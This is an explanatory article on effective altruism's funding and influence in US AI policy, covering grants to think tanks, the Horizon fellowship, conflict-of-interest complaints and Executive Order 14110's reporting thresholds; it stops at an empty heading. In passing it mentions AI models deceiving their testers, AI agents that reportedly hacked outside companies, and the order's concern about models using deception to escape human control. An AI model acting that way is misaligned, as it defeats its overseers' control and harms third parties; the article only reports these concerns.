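# Effective altruism in US AI policy, and the charge that it distracts from present-day harms

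## What effective altruism is and how it came to AI policy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. It developed among philosophers and charity analysts concerned mainly with global poverty. Since about 2019, donors and organisations linked to EA have also paid for research, staff and lobbying on artificial intelligence in Washington. They worry mainly about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, whether through misuse or by acting on its own. This includes existential risk, which threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics argue that lawmakers have little time for AI and that talk of catastrophe diverts it from present-day harms such as biased decisions, copyright infringement, loss of privacy and misinformation.

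### From a famine to a pledge

The movement traces its ideas to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when people were dying in East Bengal for lack of food, shelter and medical care. Singer argued that if people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins good clothes. He reasoned that the duty depends on how much the child needs help and how little the rescuer gives up, so it is the same if the child is in another country or if other people could also help. He concluded that people in rich countries ought to give up many comforts to save strangers abroad. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, a summary of the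 essay, credits it with inspiring the modern effort to give effectively.

Singer argued that people should give but left open where. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good individual charities do. Earlier evaluators had looked at things like overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP in a report in The Standard. A charity can do well on both and still achieve nothing. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income.

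Comparing two malaria charities is one thing. Choosing between malaria and factory farming, or between either of those and nuclear war, needs a wider yardstick, and effective altruists settled on three tests. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. Multiplied together, they give an estimate of what one more dollar achieves:

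*good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)*

The last term, neglectedness, has a large effect on the result. A million dollars adds 10% to the budget of a $10 million field but only 0.1% to that of a $1 billion field. A donor who follows the formula may therefore pass over a serious problem because other people are already funding work on it.

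### How the movement arrived at AI

If distance in space does not matter morally, perhaps distance in time does not either. Longtermism, which MacAskill did much to develop, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people count morally, that there may be an enormous number of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so longtermists give great weight to avoiding it.

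The idea that AI might be the cause to prioritize came largely from rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It shares many members with EA, as well as a preference for reasoning in probabilities. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity. The problem appeared to meet two of the three tests, because the stakes were extremely high and almost nobody was working on it, but it was unclear whether research or law could do anything about it.

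Many effective altruists then took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI could do both immense good and immense harm, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York in October 2026, recalled that AI's rise as a cause within the movement had at first put him off, though he has since changed his mind.

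In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause in the movement, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, so he has an interest in showing the movement's breadth. But others can check his claim about spending, and it fits the movement's origins.

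### A worked example, and where it breaks

People moved from malaria nets to AI by reasoning about expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by the probability of bringing it about. The figures below are invented, but the argument has the same structure as the one effective altruists used.

Suppose that $50 million spent on malaria nets would save 10,000 people who will otherwise certainly die. Suppose too that there is a 1% chance of AI killing everyone within thirty years, and that $50 million of safety research would cut that chance by a thousandth of itself, from 1% to 0.999%. That is a fall of one in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

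*8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000*

So the research comes out eight times better than the nets, even though it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of affecting whether humanity survives.

Longtermism adds future lives to the calculation. If survival would let another 80 trillion people live, the same research saves about 800 million expected lives, and it would match the nets even if it cut the chance of extinction by only one in 8 billion. Counting that many future people makes almost any definite benefit to people alive today worth less than a small reduction in extinction risk. Critics object to this ranking. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that studies automated decision-making, says longtermism gives the probability of extinction more weight than present improvements such as building a hospital.

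The more common objection is to the 1%. Doctors can estimate deaths from malaria because malaria kills people every year. No AI has ever wiped out a species, so there is no record to count, and any probability is somebody's judgement. The answer moves with that judgement. Keeping the assumption that research cuts the risk by a thousandth, and counting only people alive now:

| Chance that AI kills everyone within thirty years | Expected lives saved by the research | Lives saved by the nets |
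|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 80 | 10,000 |

The nets are the better choice once the chance falls below about one in 800. The thousandth is as much a guess as the 1%, and it could even be negative, since worry about AI can lead people to build it. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the danger he saw in the technology, according to The Standard, and OpenAI became one of the companies leading the race to develop it.

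Effective altruists reply that a government still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, even if it declines to name a probability. If it spends nothing, it is treating the probability as very low, which is also a guess. They also argue that the case for acting does not depend on distant generations. If the danger falls within the next few decades, most of the people at risk are already alive, and the table above counts only people alive today. MacAskill and his fellow researcher Fin Moorhouse give a reason to think it might come that soon. In a passage that AlgorithmWatch quotes, they estimate that the effective cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. AlgorithmWatch takes such forecasts as a sign of technological determinism, the habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable.

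The second answer does meet the complaint about hypothetical people, but it makes the argument depend much more on getting the probability right. Without the 80 trillion, the research has to cut the chance of extinction by at least one in 800,000 to match the nets, rather than one in 8 billion. The argument becomes less exotic, but a growth rate still can't settle that probability, because it bears on when very capable systems might arrive and hardly at all on whether they would kill anyone.

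The example counts only deaths, but most present-day harms from AI are not deaths. To include a biased hiring tool in the same calculation, someone has to decide how many unfairly rejected applicants count as much as one life. A person who sees discrimination as the violation of a right may refuse to make that comparison at all. The dispute over AI policy is therefore partly about how likely the harms are and partly about whether they should be compared this way, and better forecasts would not resolve the second disagreement.

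### Two research communities

The dispute is mostly between two groups of researchers. AI ethics researchers study present-day harms. They compare a tool's error rates across races and sexes, trace whose work went into its training data, and examine what happens to people when an automated system wrongly denies them a benefit. AI safety researchers study whether increasingly capable systems will do what their developers intend, whether anyone could tell if they did not, and whether such systems could help a user build a weapon. Many AI safety researchers are linked to EA through a grant or their own involvement in the movement, but many others have no such link.

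*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news report on tech-funded effective altruists taking policy jobs in Washington, reports that regulators there were used to practical disputes about racial profiling, disinformation, copyright and lost jobs, while the newcomers talked about human survival. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, said the newcomers were "talking about a whole different topic, in a whole different style".

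Research on present-day harms and research on AI safety are closely related. Developers train modern AI systems on vast numbers of examples instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what the systems will do. A hiring model that marks down women's applications and a model that deceives its testers have both learned something their makers did not want. Researchers in both groups therefore have reason to ask for testing before release, disclosure by companies and inspection by outsiders. Some people in AI safety go further and argue that if a company cannot keep its product from hurting today's users, there is no reason to trust it with anything more powerful.

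The division between present and future harms has also shifted, because by 2026 AI systems were doing some of what safety researchers had long described as a future danger. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, mention a spate of episodes in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, hacked outside companies.

What remains between the groups is a disagreement about priority: which harms to investigate first, and which ones a busy legislator should hear about.

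### Who counts as "EA-linked"

The movement's influence is harder to measure because no one can say who belongs to it. EA has no leader, official spokesperson or membership roll. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey of adherents in which 70% leaned left, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.4. Without a roll to sample from, the survey can describe only the people who chose to answer it. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit and attended the same New York conference as Brandes, called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". On that view, a person could share most of EA's ideas without identifying as an effective altruist.

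People have had good reason to avoid the label "effective altruist" since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The movement, which had grown steadily for years, lost one of its three largest donors, and the scandal badly damaged its reputation. Robinson says the movement is now recovering, and points to attendance at the New York conference. But Trump administration officials have since begun using the label as a term of abuse, which is another reason to avoid it.

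Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known disputed case. He says he is not part of the movement. The ties around him are nonetheless close, and mostly a matter of public record:

- He signed the Giving What We Can pledge early on.
- Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, was once his roommate, and later married his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on safety strategy.
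- Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic.
- Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat in 2025 on the trust that Anthropic set up to have a say in how the company is run.

Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not "identify with that terminology", a remark that Curi and Caputo repeat. Elsewhere she has compared her position to that of someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party. Many effective altruists found the *Wired* remark evasive. A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 named both her and her brother Dario among the people who built the EA network. News editors differ on Dario Amodei's position. The AFP report in Khaleej Times describes him as distancing himself from the movement, while eNCA (2026) ran the same report under the same title with a photo caption saying he "now denies any link". The report's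 description is fair, but the caption would be hard to reconcile with the list above.

An organisation is EA-linked if EA donors supply most of its money or people active in the movement lead it. These facts are easier to check than anyone's beliefs, and they don't depend on what the staff call themselves. Often only one condition holds. A think tank, for example, can depend on an EA donor's grants and employ nobody involved in the movement. Meeting either condition does not prove a motive. Anthropic doesn't fit either condition well. Three of the movement's largest donors backed it early on, but it has since raised money from far beyond the movement. Its leaders have old friends and family in EA but don't call themselves effective altruists.

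## How grants, think tanks and fellowships brought its concerns to Washington

Much of the EA-linked money in US AI policy comes from one couple. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the funds of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Some of their money goes to think tanks, whose researchers write reports, testify before Congress and sometimes leave for government jobs. They also fund a fellowship that pays technical experts to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described both kinds of funding in October 2023.

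By 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Its giving across all causes exceeded $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half from the year before (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). It is unclear how much of that went to AI, because some grants are not public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* used the public ones and could not put a figure on the rest. Global health still gets very large sums. Coefficient Giving first committed $175 million for 2026 to the charities GiveWell recommends, then raised that to $1 billion.

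### Grants to think tanks

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. The foundation explained its reasons in the public record of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected more frequent demands for government action if AI kept improving, and it thought the effects of that action would depend on details that were hard to foresee, so it wanted policymakers to have good advice available. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. One of its doubts about the grant was that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, could bring on regulation that might be premature and harmful.

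Open Philanthropy was therefore funding expertise well before any bill, at a stage when it was wary of new rules. But it looked for advisers with a particular outlook. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy described him as unusually attentive to risks from new technology and believed he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Helen Toner, the centre's director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

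Open Philanthropy also gave the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, $400,000 for AI seminars, partly to "identify and empower influential experts". It called this a key part of its strategy, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* also mentions scholarships and support for career advice.

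In 2021, when it had more than 50 full-time staff, CSET announced that former employees were working for the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress, and that current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. It described preparing staff for such posts as one of its services.

Matheny went to the Biden White House in 2021 and then became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that Washington has long relied on for technical advice. Open Philanthropy supported him there with at least six gifts, all for him to spend at his discretion. Politico described the first, of $5.5 million, as money for research on potential risks from advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and later used part of a $10.5 million gift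 for a new centre on China.

The foundation's records also allow a check on the sums in the press:

| Recipient | Politico's figures, October 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grant records | Total in those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55m (2019), $42m (2021) | $55m (2019), $8m and $38.9m (2021) | $101.9m |
| RAND | $5.5m for AI and $10m for biosecurity (2023) | $5.5m, $10.5m, $2.5m, $5m and $6m for AI and technology policy; $14m for biosecurity | $43.5m |

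The CSET figures differ slightly because the centre announced a $42 million increase, while Open Philanthropy listed an $8 million grant in January 2021 separately from the larger one that August. The difference is wider for RAND, which on these records received nearly three times as much as Politico reported. Open Philanthropy lists $14 million for biosecurity where Politico had $10 million, and most of the remaining gifts came after the article. They include $2.5 million and $5 million given in 2024, and a later $6 million for the institute's technology and security centre, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

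A third grantee, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), works mainly on defence. Its grants included $4.8 million over three years for work on AI policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. An earlier grant, in 2020, went to its researcher Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models.

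All three think tanks told Politico that the money did not determine their conclusions. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stressed AI's real-world harms as well as its long-term risks. RAND said strict guidelines keep funders from influencing its analysis. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources. CSET also has other donors, but they have given much less. For example, CSET reported that the Hewlett Foundation has given CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI $5 million over five years.

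Nothing in the grant records contradicts these assurances. A gift the chief executive can spend freely gives the donor less control over a particular report than a commissioned study would. But a donor who picks a director for his outlook has less need to control the reports. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. Open Philanthropy's influence probably lay mostly in deciding whose research to pay for, which guidelines on editorial independence do not cover.

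Newer groups with varying links to the movement appeared in 2023, and not all of them were funded by Open Philanthropy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money through Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. Daniel Colson started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. He had once helped run a project to set up EA student groups, but has since tried to distance himself from the movement. Eric Gastfriend, who co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, told Matsakis that he was paying for his own organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, entirely himself.

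Coefficient Giving now intends to do more of this work. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, as its first managing director of public policy. He took over US AI policy from Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended many of the grants above. Watney also began hiring a team of what Coefficient Giving calls "grantmakers, operators, and policy entrepreneurs". Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* named staff time as the organisation's main constraint.

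### How the Horizon fellowship works

Fellows work inside congressional offices, whereas a think tank has to persuade those offices to read its reports. The main EA-linked programme for placing fellows is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, in Politico's words. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, gave a slightly different account, saying that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows directly. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

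Horizon selects and pays the fellows, and a congressional office, federal agency or think tank hosts each one and supervises the work. Horizon says it does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices and that the host decides what they do. Levine said Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even in the early period.

The fellowships pay enough to attract people with technical careers. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care. At the full fellow rate, including health care, $2.9 million would support about 22 fellows for a year, before the programme's running costs.

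According to Politico, the fellowships rely on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. An office gets an expert without having to pay for one. A page on Open Philanthropy's website said fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

Offices accept the offer because few of their staff understand the technology, a shortage that supporters and critics of the programme both acknowledge. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told Politico that government offices should have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

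In 2023 Horizon fellows worked for several senators central to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied particularly on Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a Horizon fellow, although Young's specialised in biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was proposing an AI licensing scheme with the Republican Josh Hawley, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. At least two attended the closed Senate forum in September where technology executives and researchers discussed AI with senators.

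The programme has since grown, and its placements have come to lean Republican. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a 2025 report by a conservative news outlet, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found others in the Commerce Department, the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a third-party summary, lists more than 150 placements over three years, a cohort of 27 and plans for state-level fellowships in Texas. It also reports that over 90% of fellows go on to full-time policy or government jobs, which, if roughly right, means that paying a fellow's salary for a year often starts a longer career in that work.

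Horizon's donors have become harder to trace. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. That year, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows beyond the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which lists donations from tax filings, shows $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable for 2024. Both manage accounts that let donors give without being named in the filing. Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The list includes unrelated foundations, such as Packard, which gave $75,000, but it can't show who supplied most of the money.

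### The conflict-of-interest complaint

Tim Stretton directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on topics where their backers could gain. He described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest. The Examiner reprinted the quotation in 2025.

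Stretton's description needs some care, since a foundation paid these fellows and no AI company did. It fits only if the foundation and the companies had closely shared interests. Politico found several ties that might support that:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year, and in 2023 the two companies shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.
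- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members in October 2023. Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, had earlier led the foundation.
- Matheny joined Anthropic's governance trust in September 2023, while he was also deciding how to spend Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND.

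The financial tie to OpenAI is weaker than the one to Anthropic. Levine said the $30 million was a grant for safety work and gave the foundation no equity in OpenAI. Moskovitz, however, owned part of Anthropic and stood to profit if its value rose. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny. Those statements answer the charge that the two men were enriching themselves, but a board member can favour a company for reasons other than money.

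Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to charity, to make AI safer, and promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that in 2025 he transferred the stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer removes most of the case that he stands to profit personally, but the charity still has a financial interest in Anthropic, since it will have more to give if the company does well.

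David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was mainly concerned about disclosure. He thought Open Philanthropy's use of Horizon suggested it was trying to hide where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts on Capitol Hill through an ostensibly independent foundation.

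"Mask" is a strong word for a programme that Open Philanthropy described on its own website. The programme's site also listed fellows' previous employers, including OpenAI, so a reporter could work out the connections. But a congressional aide who met a Horizon fellow could not tell from the name that Moskovitz's money helped fund the salary, and Horizon made this harder to find out by refusing to disclose the share. Skaggs's request for full disclosure is reasonable even if nobody meant to hide anything.

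Horizon and Open Philanthropy both responded that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows. That shows the arrangement is common, but it does little to answer Stretton's objection, which would apply equally to any other fellowship whose backer has an interest in the fellow's subject.

### Whether the funder screened for beliefs

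Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows hold varied views on them. But Politico found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Open Philanthropy added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to share any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the sentence about shared interests.

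The document does not prove that anyone screened applicants for their beliefs, since a person can be interested in catastrophic risk and still think it overblown. It was also written for the first round, before Horizon had fully separated from its patron. But people who worry about a danger are more likely to describe themselves as interested in it, so an invitation to people interested in catastrophic risk would tend to attract those who worry about it, even if the selectors ignored applicants' opinions.

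There is some evidence that the fellows do disagree. A source close to Horizon, who was clearly sympathetic to the institute, told the Washington Examiner that they hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and on restricting chip exports. Some have also published essays, which anyone can check, against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation of AI.

In a call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving rules out work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", but tells applicants that many strong candidates will disagree with its staff. A researcher who doubts that AI poses such risks could in principle win a grant, but a study of biased hiring tools would not qualify unless it also bore on catastrophic risk.

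### A White House adviser on Georgetown's payroll

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also allowed a CSET researcher to work in the White House. In 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022, used the personnel act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team. Buchanan helped shape the administration's AI policy and played a leading role in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

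According to the Examiner's own evidence, the reimbursement meant that taxpayers, rather than Moskovitz, bore the cost of Buchanan's time as a White House adviser, even though he stayed on the payroll of a university centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Under a Horizon fellowship, by contrast, the non-profit covers the salary. Open Philanthropy had contributed earlier by funding the centre where Buchanan and Matheny worked together.

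Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had named Moskovitz in letters to federal agencies and argued that large AI companies were using people hired in this way to shape policy from the inside, against their competitors.

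The Examiner discusses the chip restrictions alongside a letter in which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. But that letter dates from 2025, and the Biden administration had announced its first controls in October 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Anthropic's support for the policy more than two years later is poor evidence that the company brought it about. The Examiner also cautions that the ties do not mean CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

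### From access to influence

Access is easier to establish. Within roughly a year, a programme that began with about $3 million had fellows working for all three of Schumer's chief partners on AI. By comparison, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Lobbying covers many subjects besides AI, so the sums don't measure relative power, but the difference may explain why a donor would find fellowships attractive.

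The fellows' effect is much less clear, and the offices that discussed them tended to play down their role. Young's office told Politico that its fellow had limited involvement in AI. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow, while Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Senators have reason to present their bills as their own work, so these accounts don't settle the question either.

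Horizon's published profiles describe one fellow who did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had helped. But national security hawks also favour restricting China's access to chips, and a senator who cares about the subject is more likely to want a fellow who understands it. The press investigations did not compare drafts from before and after a fellow's arrival, or check whether similar offices without a fellow acted differently, and showing influence would require one or the other.

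The clearest link between a grantee and a specific proposal involves RAND. In April 2023, the month of the foundation's $5.5 million gift to RAND, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. In the email, which Politico obtained, Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the plan was not final, and that the foundation's money had not influenced its recommendations. That September, Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

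## From expert advice to federal rules on advanced AI

The plan Alstott circulated in April 2023 would have required companies to get a government licence to develop the most powerful AI systems. Six months later, President Biden signed an executive order that only required them to file reports. People at RAND contributed to both, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much of their advice the government took.

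### Two licensing plans

Alstott told recipients that the plan was "not a RAND report". According to Politico, he wanted Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Matheny, his chief executive, also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their own licensing scheme in a legislative framework, an outline for a future law.

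Alstott said he had already circulated his plan in Congress, so someone in either senator's office may have read it. But lawmakers had also heard the idea from others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had urged them to license developers of advanced AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", even though his company had closer ties to effective altruism than Altman's did. Congress enacted neither plan, and federal law still does not require a licence to train or release a model.

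Alstott's proposal had changed slightly by the time he testified to the Senate that September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) recommended that independent assessors examine a powerful model before training, at intervals during it and again before release. The government could hold back a model that failed until its developer fixed the problem, which would give it much of the power of a licensing agency. He compared the process to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.

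His main reason was that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it online. He also told the senators that existing models could already help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, though his written testimony cited no experiment showing this.

### What developers had to report

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) covered what it called dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are highly skilled at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and using deception to escape human control.

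Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and how they guarded them
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

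The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. But this part of the order did not require companies to run these tests, and it gave no official the power to stop a release. The order's definition of red-teaming mentioned discriminatory outputs, but bias was not among the interim reporting topics. The order dealt with civil rights separately.

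The White House may have required only reporting because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for the national defence. Requiring permission for a model, with the power to refuse it, would probably have needed a new law, and Congress was not close to passing one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, shortly before the deadline. That September it proposed to make the reporting permanent. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), companies would notify BIS every quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days.

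BIS justified the rule mostly by the needs of the defence industry, and its reasons did not depend on effective altruism. It wanted to know whether arms manufacturers could get AI models that were reliable and hard to hack, and what hostile governments or terrorists might do with such models. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, said the reports would help officials understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems", according to BIS.

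### Whether a model crosses the threshold

The order set an interim threshold that required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

A standard estimate for today's language models is

*training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

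where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For three invented models, this gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Threshold | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
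| General model A | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No |
| General model B | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Biological model | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Yes |

Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single step. If Model B's developer counted that step as one operation, the model's total would halve to 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The proposed rule prevented this by counting the step as two operations.

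The threshold is easy to check because a developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. But nobody knows at that point what the model will be able to do, so the threshold is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods could also produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the order required officials to update the figure regularly. In September 2024 BIS thought the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the limits for models or computing clusters.

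The order also covered anyone with a cluster of linked machines in one data centre that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. Leading AI chips of the time performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the limit corresponded to around 100,000 chips, or perhaps half that number if they did less precise arithmetic. Alstott had suggested a much stricter rule, with reporting to begin at about 10,000 chips.

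### Who wrote the reporting duties

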